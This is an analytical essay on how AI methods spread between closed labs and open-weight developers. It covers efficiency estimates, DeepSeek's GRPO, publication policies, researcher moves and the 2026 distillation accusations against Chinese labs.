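Byrnes thinks people often count hardware tuning twice. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys many more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back up to 60%. That is difficult work, and the lab might well record it as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. But the lab now has more chips running at the same 60% as before, so multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 would count the improvement twice.

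Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, so the price fell about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he has never trained a language model.

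A later experiment supports Byrnes's guesses fairly well. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel (the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis) and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient and better data made it 12 times as efficient; Byrnes had guessed 5 and 8. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb a lot of mediocre text. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that would not show up in small-scale measures of efficiency.

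If know-how is mostly data, some of it is harder to leak than an algorithm. An engineer can explain a new optimizer to a new employer in a conversation, but can't take along a collection of expert-written examples that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Closed labs spend billions on data, so this advantage also depends partly on money. But Patel and Han got their twelvefold gain entirely from data sets that anyone, including the closed labs, can download.

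## How much closed labs gain from open research

A published result saves a closed lab time only if the lab doesn't already have it and someone there notices it, tests it and puts it to use. It saves at most the time the lab would have needed to find that result, or an equally good one, by itself.

### Less time and less gain

These conditions multiply together:

expected time saved = chance that the lab lacks the result × chance that it then adopts it × time it would otherwise have needed

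Here is an example in which all the numbers are illustrative:

| | Closed lab | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lacking the result | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of adopting it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time otherwise needed | 2 months | 4 months |
| Expected time saved | 0.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Compute | 10 units | 1 unit |
| Time saved × compute | 3 | 1.6 |

The open developer saves more than five times as much time as the closed lab. But the closed lab has ten times as much compute, so each month it saves lets it use a better method on ten times as many chips. Measured by time saved multiplied by compute, the closed lab gains nearly twice as much as the open developer. In this example, the closed lab gains more despite saving less time whenever it has more than about 5.3 times the open developer's compute.

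Multiplying by compute makes sense if we care about total effective compute in the world, but it overstates the closed lab's gain if we care about the speed of research. In the model Tadepalli used, ten times the research compute makes a lab with the same staff improve its methods only 2.8 times as fast. If we use 2.8 as the weight, the closed lab's gain falls to about 0.8, half the open developer's. There are also several open developers, and five of them would together gain 8 even if we weight by compute. For someone worried mainly about how soon the leading lab will build something dangerous, the relevant figure is the lab's unweighted gain of 0.3 months, or about nine days.

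Getting one result nine days sooner doesn't bring the lab's whole schedule forward by nine days, though. Kowalski's *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism* reports that OpenAI's research department had about 600 people, citing the MAD Podcast's interview with Jerry Tworek, then OpenAI's vice president of research (*How GPT-5 Thinks*, 2025). If ten of them would have spent two months on a method that an outsider then published, the paper saves 20 person-months, or about one day of the whole department's work.

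The lab also gets to use the method sooner, which can matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more out of its compute, most worth a factor of about 1.2, some a factor of 2, and a very few a factor of 10. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 1.2 equals about seven weeks of ordinary progress and a factor of 2 equals six months. A lab that gets a twofold improvement two months early can train during those two months as cheaply as it otherwise would have half a year later. After that it would have had the method anyway, so its only lasting gain is what it did in those two months.

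The rare large improvements also make averages a bad guide for an individual author who wants to avoid speeding up the leading lab. Suppose that 99 papers out of 100 save the lab nothing and one saves it six months. The average saving is then less than two days per paper, even though the author of that one paper sped up the lab by six months.

### Estimates from the GPT-3 era

No one has measured the three quantities in the formula for a leading lab. The nearest direct estimates come from a researcher's 2022 study of how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to another, and they concern code that OpenAI never published. The researcher guessed that if OpenAI had released the code it used to train GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (90% confidence interval one to six months), and Meta would have finished OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, about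 two weeks sooner (one to six weeks).

The researcher attributed the difference to staffing. Meta had more engineers and more experienced ones, so it depended less on other people's code. Most of EleutherAI's contributors also worked on the project far less than full time, which makes any delay longer.

In proportion, though, the savings are similar. EleutherAI worked on its code for about 14 months and Meta's project logbook covers about 11 weeks, so the savings come to 14% and 18%. The two periods don't cover quite the same work, and the estimates are rough, but Meta's smaller saving clearly owes a lot to its shorter project. Weighting by compute even reverses the order. EleutherAI trained its model on 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips and Meta used 992. Two weeks of Meta's chips is about 2,000 chip-weeks, while two months of EleutherAI's is about 830. (That assumes the chips would otherwise have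 sat idle, and some would surely have had other work.)

Some of what OpenAI did publish also helped. Its GPT-3 paper gave the hyperparameters, settings such as how strongly each training step adjusts the weights. Finding good values takes many trial runs, and the researcher estimated that knowing them saves 8% of the compute needed to replicate the model, or about $440,000. EleutherAI probably saved two weeks by basing its own settings on them. Meta then trained OPT partly on EleutherAI's public data set, the Pile. That may have saved Meta more than a week, although adapting other people's data sometimes takes more work than it saves.

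Neither EleutherAI nor Meta was at the frontier. The researcher was 90% confident that training code published a year or more after a model would speed up the next releases of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, by at most a month. These developers already had private code that did the same job. This is fairly good evidence that a public copy of last year's model does little to help the leading developers.

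The researcher made an exception for published code with large efficiency improvements that even a top developer lacked. Such code could matter a great deal, but the case studies contained no clear example of it. People who worry about publishing today mostly worry about such code, so the 2022 estimates can't resolve the debate over publishing.

### Results the leaders already had

Some open research tries to reproduce what closed labs do. In *Why I build open language models* (Interconnects, 2024), Nathan Lambert explained his plans at the Allen Institute for AI. He thought open developers were possibly years behind at reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Closed labs approached it differently from academics, so he proposed to reproduce the closed labs' work and share it. If he succeeded, students and start-ups would learn a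 lot, but the closed labs would learn almost nothing because they were already doing this work.

Many of the biggest discoveries came from the labs with the most compute. Epoch AI lists scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer, all from OpenAI and Google. If these labs usually make the important discoveries first, an outsider's result is unlikely to be new to them.

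DeepSeek-R1 seems to fit this pattern. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek published R1 and described how it trained the model. A few days later, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek's paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Amodei said that R1 essentially replicated o1, and he found it much less interesting than DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it on.

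These statements are credible, since o1-preview did come first, but Chen's covers only *some* of the core ideas. DeepSeek had also trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a repost of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the big labs or whether Amodei was deliberately underemphasising it. The essay doesn't mention R1-Zero, so it doesn't answer the question.

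Other closed labs did not necessarily know what OpenAI knew. Tworek, who led the work on o1, credited DeepSeek with speeding up some of OpenAI's American competitors. According to Kowalski's summary of the interview, Tworek said that many US labs had no advanced research programme in reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek's open algorithm let them start training reasoning models sooner. He didn't name the labs or say how many months sooner. Still, he had little reason to exaggerate how much a rival had helped other rivals, and his remark suggests that one publication can save the leader almost no time while helping the closed labs just behind it.

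### Tools, methods and people they took in

The best evidence that closed labs adopt open research is their use of open software. In January 2020, OpenAI announced that it would standardise on PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks from Facebook (now Meta). OpenAI reported that PyTorch had cut the time needed to try ideas in generative modelling from weeks to days. Unlike the gain from a single finding, a gain like this recurs with every experiment.

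OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss also lists two outside methods besides the rotary embedding from Zhuiyi Technology. One is FlashAttention, which a Stanford-led group published in 2022. It speeds up attention, the step in which a model works out how each piece of text relates to the others, by moving less data around inside the chip. The other is YaRN, a way of adapting a model to longer texts, which came largely from Nous Research and EleutherAI, two groups that do most of their work in the open. So one of the richest closed labs builds on the work of much smaller developers. However, OpenAI knew that anyone could inspect gpt-oss and may have kept to public methods to avoid revealing its own, so we can't tell from the card how much of GPT-6 Astra came from outside.

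Closed labs' published interpretability work has also drawn on open research. In 2024, OpenAI researchers analysed GPT-4's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features, some of which people can recognise. They used a variant that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey of the University of Toronto had published in 2013. Anthropic and outside researchers had separately applied sparse autoencoders to language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Anthropic didn't need the outsiders' paper to get started, and using every detail of it would have saved the company little time.

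Soares feared that interpretability would eventually make models stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic used the method to study models they had already trained, so neither of these cases is an example of that.

Closed labs can hire researchers who publish openly as well as read their papers. Keller Jordan, lead author of the blog post that introduced the Muon optimizer, joined OpenAI soon after publishing it. He brought whatever he had learned from failed experiments, which papers rarely report. Epoch AI notes that researchers move both ways between developers with a lot of compute and those with little, but that moves from universities to industry are especially common.

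The formula leaves out part of this benefit, because a lab can use a paper to decide whom to hire even if it already has the method. The hire may also slow open research, since the new employee will probably publish less. Jordan's move doesn't show that OpenAI uses Muon. Moonshot has said that it trains with a version of Muon, but OpenAI has not disclosed which optimizer it uses for its strongest models.

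### DeepSeek's attention and GRPO

Much of the dispute concerns methods that closed labs may have adopted, which outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) reviewed the techniques behind DeepSeek-V3 and R1, including multi-head latent attention, refinements to mixture-of-experts models, and training the model to predict several tokens at once.

Latent attention reduces the memory a model needs as it writes. A model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for all the text so far so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text and can fill much of a chip's memory. Latent attention stores a compressed version instead, which lets the same chips handle longer texts or more customers. DeepSeek first described the method in May 2024, well before V3 made the company famous.

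Amodei called DeepSeek's cache management and its work on mixture of experts particularly innovative. He expected US and Chinese labs to apply its efficiency methods soon, to the extent that the US labs had not already discovered them. That is unusually direct for the head of a closed lab, but he did not say which of the methods Anthropic already had, which would have been the most useful detail.

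Amodei also predicted that US companies would match DeepSeek's low costs without copying it. He estimated that ordinary progress would have made a model as good as the leading US ones three to four times cheaper within a year. DeepSeek-V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of two, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much as they had. The two predictions are consistent if US labs were likely to adopt whatever they lacked but would soon have found something equally good, which in the formula means a high chance of adoption and a short time otherwise needed. Amodei was arguing at the time that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China, which gave him a reason to call its costs normal. His praise for its engineering is more persuasive because it didn't help that argument.

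Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Tworek credited. DeepSeek published it in early 2024, in a paper on mathematics. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *i* receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose that two answers out of eight are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The standard earlier method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which makes it simpler and cheaper.

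Wolfe's *GRPO++* notes that open developers used GRPO to train most open reasoning models, although the original version has subtle problems that can disrupt training, especially at large scale. In September 2025, people argued publicly about whether closed labs needed GRPO, after employees of frontier labs suggested that it was less advanced than what they used themselves.

Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, thought the two sides meant different things by "GRPO". In the narrow sense, GRPO is the algorithm as DeepSeek first published it. That algorithm penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference version, but mistakenly leaves out a correction that the penalty needs when a slightly older copy of the model wrote the answers. In the broad sense, GRPO is the family of methods that open researchers developed from the original, which had helped some models with 7 billion parameters beat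 models with 32 billion on mathematics and logic tests. A lab could therefore be well ahead of the original algorithm and still learn from the later methods.

Turing Post guessed that closed labs were most likely building on GRPO rather than discarding it, but conceded that few details were public. If that guess is right, DeepSeek's work belongs with the methods closed labs adopted from open research. For any lab that had a better algorithm before DeepSeek published, it belongs with the methods the lab already had. An employee's remark that GRPO is behind the frontier is consistent with both possibilities, because a lab that adopted it in 2024 could have improved on it by September 2025.

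Open data can be just as hard to classify. In Interconnects, Lambert describes the data set behind Molmo, the Allen Institute's first model to handle images as well as text, as something the frontier labs had not worked out. Lambert works at the institute, so he is not a neutral judge, and he gives no evidence that a closed lab later used the data or copied his colleagues' method of collecting it.

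### Who is best placed to use it

The illustrative example gave both developers the same chance of adopting a result, which may be wrong. In 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company's ability to use outside knowledge, which they called absorptive capacity, depends on its own research. If so, the firms that do the most research also make the best use of other people's research.

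We can put this into the formula by raising the closed lab's chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowering the open developer's to 0.2. Their expected savings are then similar, at 0.54 months for the closed lab and 0.64 months for the open developer. With ten times the compute, the closed lab would gain more than eight times as much as the open developer.

The theory fits AI quite well, because the big labs have the compute to check whether a method still works on a large model. Epoch AI says the labs still follow the academic literature. They would have little reason to do so if they already knew everything in it.

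Epoch also suggests that the big labs may stick to training methods they trust, since a failed training run costs them more. If so, open developers will sometimes test ideas that a closed lab would not have tried for years. When one of those ideas works and its developer publishes it, the closed lab gets the result without having taken the risk. Such a result would save the lab the most time, because the lab didn't have it and wasn't about to look for it.

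However, not all open research is useful to closed labs. Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI before moving to the coding company Cursor, did a doctorate in reinforcement learning between 2017 and 2022, when academics thought they were making rapid progress. Looking back in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he thinks the field had fitted its methods too closely to its benchmarks, and that people don't use much of that research today. Universities tended to reward mathematically elaborate ideas, which came with extra settings that researchers could adjust until the scores went up. The ideas that lasted were mostly simple ones that worked on many problems when given more compute.

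Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, complains in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025) that papers on reinforcement learning concentrate on the optimisation algorithm, though he thinks the real innovation is in where the data comes from. Work on data is harder to turn into a clear story, so academics publish less of it. He considers GRPO interesting mainly because DeepSeek paired it with a trustworthy reward, based on whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, which is harder to dispute than a reward based on what people prefer.

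Both men describe a low chance that a lab will adopt any given paper's method, and both have seen the work from inside OpenAI. But Nair's example ends in 2022, and neither complaint applies to every paper. Muon and GRPO are simple methods, so by Nair's standard they are more likely than most to be adopted. A lab with a lot of absorptive capacity should also be good at rejecting papers that won't help it, so it could ignore most papers and still gain more than anyone else from the few it uses.

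Companies may also be paying less attention to outside research than they once did. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) analysed about 49,800 AI papers and found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite other industry-funded work. They cite relatively little other research, even though the number of papers without industry funding has grown faster. They also tend to cite recent work, so outdated reading doesn't fully explain the pattern. This is some evidence against the idea that the richest companies draw most widely on outside knowledge, but it is weak evidence about closed labs, because it covers only published research and engineers can use a method without citing it.

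Cohen and Levinthal's argument also implies differences among open developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot do a great deal of research and can test other people's ideas at fairly large scale, so their chance of adoption should be much higher than the 0.2 in the example. For a start-up or university group with a few dozen chips, it might be below 0.2. If so, the leading open developers still save more time than the closed labs, while the smallest may save hardly any on methods that help only in large training runs.

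### Why adoption is hard to observe

A closed lab usually doesn't have to disclose that it has adopted a published method. Its customers see answers and prices, but can't tell from them which algorithm the lab used. If the lab's next model is cheaper to run, the lab might have copied DeepSeek's compressed cache, invented something similar or bought better chips. Mertens and colleagues estimated shared progress, but their estimate doesn't show which ideas came from papers.

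Employees of closed labs reveal little about how much their work draws on open research. McGrath told Latent Space that when he meets people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, they all say they are working on "stuff and things". According to Turing Post, one of the OpenAI posts that started the quarrel over GRPO soon disappeared. The remaining public statements come from people with something at stake. A lab that admits to copying a rival weakens its claim to be ahead and may worry its investors. Open researchers have the opposite incentive, because their reputations and funding improve when people believe the leading labs depend on them.

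The labs' own records would help most in measuring this gain. An evaluator could pick fifty methods that outsiders had published over two years and ask one lab when its staff first discussed each idea, when they first tested it, whether they adopted it, and how much compute it saved. Dates from before publication would show what share of the methods the lab already had. The other methods would show how often and how quickly the lab adopts what it lacks.

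How long a lab would have needed without the paper is harder to estimate, because no log records it. An evaluator could look at labs that missed or ignored a paper and later reached the same result alone. Comparing several labs would also help. If three of them found a method independently within two months, a fourth would probably have found it soon as well.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that a lab might allow an outsider to collect such data, though not necessarily to publish it. An anonymous survey would be cheaper and would reveal fewer secrets. Engineers at several labs could think of the last five changes that improved their training runs and say only whether they first came across each idea in their own team, from a new colleague or in a public paper. Even a few hundred answers would be better evidence than the public has now, provided the engineers also said whether anyone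 at their lab had already been working on the idea.

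## How knowledge reaches open developers from closed labs

Open developers also learn from closed labs, and how quickly they learn largely determines how long a closed lab's lead lasts. They can learn that something is possible, read what the labs publish, hire people who have worked there, and train on the outputs of the labs' models.

### Knowing that it can be done

The decision to spend millions of dollars on an idea is much easier for a developer once a competitor has shown that it works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect.

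In late 2020, DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than any earlier system. Outsiders knew the broad design, including that it used attention, but not the detailed architecture or the training methods. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The academics used roughly half as much compute as DeepMind, and their final training run took four weeks, so they must have spent most of the seven months on other work.

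DeepMind published its full method on the same day that RoseTTAFold came out, so we can't tell how long the academics would have needed by themselves to close the last ten points of the gap, which might have been the hardest.

Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek-R1 came out only 130 days after o1-preview. But o1 wasn't a complete surprise to other developers. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on improving a model's answers by using more compute when it responds. For these labs, o1 mostly confirmed that an approach they were already exploring deserved much more funding.

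Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic didn't release one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025, so if the rumor is true, getting the method to work in an experiment was much quicker than building a product with it.

### Why instant knowledge still leaves a delay

An open developer that understood every method in a closed model on the day of its release would still have to train its own model, which Epoch assumes would take about three months. At the pace of 2024 to 2026, closed labs would gain another three to five ECI points in that time.

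In practice the developer also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the cost of research. (Some of those experiments may be attempts to find something new, of course.)

The delay can be shorter than three months. A developer can save time by post-training a model it already has, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek did for R1. Open developers can also start work on an idea before a closed lab releases anything that uses it. The delay is longest when a new ability requires a new base model and nobody outside the lab expected that ability.

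Economists have found that firms benefit moderately from research at similar firms. Epoch cites an estimate that a 10% increase in other firms' research spending raises a company's market value by 2–3%. Market value is a poor measure of technical progress, but an effect of that size gives little reason to think that copying alone could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

### What closed labs used to publish

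Open developers once had an easier source, because the labs that are now closed simply published their methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3 or DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The catalogue gives each innovation's date, country and sector, but not the company behind it. Sorting the papers by their authors' employers gives roughly this:

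| Who published it | Innovations | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 7 | May 2023 |
| Universities | 7 | May 2024 |
| Meta | 6 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | December 2024 |
| Microsoft | 3 | October 2023 |
| Nvidia | 3 | May 2022 |
| OpenAI | 1 | July 2022 |
| Other companies | 4 | November 2023 |

The count is approximate because some papers have authors at several organisations. Google accounts for seven of the 36 entries and OpenAI for one, together 22%, while Anthropic has none. The count understates Google's contribution because its seven include the Transformer, and most of the other entries would have little use without it.

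All eight of the Google and OpenAI innovations appeared before June 2023. Twelve of the 36 innovations are newer than that, and none came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. We would expect this if closed labs had stopped publishing their best methods, but Meta and DeepSeek published eight of the twelve themselves. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, and the newest methods a company uses are especially likely to be its own. Only four of the recent innovations came from anyone else, which is too few to say much about who stopped publishing.

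The catalogue also suggests that secrecy takes a long time to hurt open developers. About half the innovations were more than two years old when Meta described Llama 3 in July 2024. One method in DeepSeek-V3, a way of dividing work inside a graphics chip, dates from 2014. If every closed lab had stopped publishing in 2023, open developers would still have had years of older papers to use.

Whether open developers can replace the missing papers themselves depends partly on how much compute the research takes. Barnett estimates that half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimate counts only the experiments in the published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts and many of the later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed more than a trivial amount of compute,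 the typical requirement has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ calculations, a quarter of Epoch's estimate for training DeepSeek-R1.

Barnett's catalogue covers only the pretraining of open models, so it can't show what closed labs have discovered and kept to themselves, or how ideas about reinforcement learning spread.

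### Stricter rules at Google DeepMind

The best-documented change in a lab's publication rules is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

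DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

A six-month embargo is about as long as the lag between closed and open models. If DeepMind publishes a method six months late, open developers may by then have matched DeepMind's older models without it, while DeepMind has already used it in newer ones. Papers that never get through the review matter more, but outsiders can't count them. It is also hard to know how much the rules changed in practice, because researchers who had trouble publishing had more reason to talk to a newspaper than those who didn't.

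### People who change jobs

Secrecy may have encouraged some researchers to leave. Nolan reports on an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to do open-ended science. DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in mid-2023, and two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan's interviews also point to better pay elsewhere and low morale, so publication rules are at most part of the explanation.

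Where these people went matters for open developers. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 14% joined OpenAI, and 21% joined Meta, which releases the weights of some of its models. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper and the inventor of another method in Barnett's catalogue, moved from Google to OpenAI, taking whatever he had learned since Google became more secretive to another closed lab.

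Some knowledge reaches open developers when people change jobs. Mistral AI, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, and Anthropic were the two main beneficiaries when DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell. Epoch AI also mentions people who moved from OpenAI to Mistral.

The strongest open-weight developers are mostly in China, though, and probably gain less from job moves. Epoch says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The effect could still be large, since one well-placed engineer could bring home a lot of knowledge, and there is no good public count of people who have moved from leading American labs to Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

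Labs also differ in how many people they lose. Zeki found that Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. Much of that difference comes from Anthropic's faster growth. Zeki puts average growth since 2022 at 152% a year for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. At those rates, for every 100 people at the start of a year, about 7 left Anthropic and 21 left OpenAI. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different periods, but it suggests that Anthropic leaks less knowledge through departures, even allowing for its growth.

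### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation doesn't require anyone to know how the closed lab built its model. In the original, strict sense, a student model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. For each token in the training text, the student tries to minimise

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where *p(v)* is the probability that the teacher gives to token *v*, *q(v)* is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. For example, if the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1, the student learns that "floor" was a reasonable choice even when the teacher wrote "mat".

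Customers of closed models usually get only the finished text. They can use the same formula by setting *p* to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others, which is ordinary training on text. People now call this distillation too. It gives the student less information per token, but the text can include worked solutions that would be expensive to get from human experts. A developer can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning.

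DeepSeek demonstrated distillation with its own model. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, some 4 billion tokens in all, and trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
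| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but not on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The 32-billion-parameter student keeps about 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest keeps 19%. One likely reason is that science questions require many facts, which a small model has less room to store.

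These scores measure how close the students came to the teacher, but not how much they gained from distillation, because the Qwen models already had some of this ability. Epoch therefore compared the students with the pretraining compute a model would normally need to reach the same scores. By this measure, distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch sensibly treats the MATH result as a warning against relying on one benchmark.

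Epoch found little broader evidence of how much compute distillation saves. The fully open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch describes as distilled from larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models do much worse on some benchmarks. Epoch calls its estimate of a several-fold saving a weak guess because the Olmo comparison is about training tokens and the OpenAI comparison is about model size, so we can't directly combine them into a saving in compute.

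### The accusations of 2026

Developers openly distil their own models without objection, but closed labs accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers.

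The table converts some of these counts into tokens, using the 10,000 tokens per exchange that Epoch assumed for MiniMax:

| Company | When | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens, if 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
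| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121 billion |

DeepSeek's February total was smaller than the 4 billion tokens it had used to distil R1, so it probably made little difference to a large model. The other totals are large enough to make a difference. Nathan Lambert and Epoch both think the amount MiniMax allegedly collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

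Open developers can benefit from closed models in ways other than distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help with its AI research, for example by developing practice environments for reinforcement learning.

None of the three companies had responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered an earlier accusation against it in June. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

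The American government has since taken Anthropic's side. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that on 8 September three agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation and called it the "critical core" of how the companies develop models. A day later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). That description is true, but it doesn't show that the Chinese companies had permission to use these models.

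Some American companies also worry that restrictions on distillation will be too broad. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with taking data without authorisation, and Meta and Microsoft were among those who signed it. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains models, so it has a commercial reason to oppose broad restrictions.

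Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained it on outputs from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A day later, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) described researchers who saw no evidence for this and pointed to the model's technical innovations. The agencies repeated the claim in September, and on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

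Fable 5 can have contributed only so much to Kimi K3, because Moonshot announced K3 about a month after Anthropic released Fable 5. That is enough time to add some of Fable 5's answers to the last stages of training, but not to build a 2026 flagship model around them. Earlier Claude models could have contributed for longer. Both sides could be partly right, since Moonshot could have made real technical advances and also trained on Claude's answers.

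DeepSeek-R1 has a similar problem, so it is a less clean example of replication than AlphaFold 2. The agencies say DeepSeek used distillation to generate training data for R1, and Just Security writes that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models in 2024. But even if the base model learned from OpenAI's outputs, DeepSeek still had to get the reinforcement learning to work, as it did with R1-Zero.

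### The limits of distillation

Reinforcement learning is the main thing a developer can't get just by copying answers. A student model that only imitates a teacher model is trained on successful answers, but it doesn't learn from its own mistakes. Lambert argues that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, and Epoch concludes that developers with little compute will probably still have to run it themselves.

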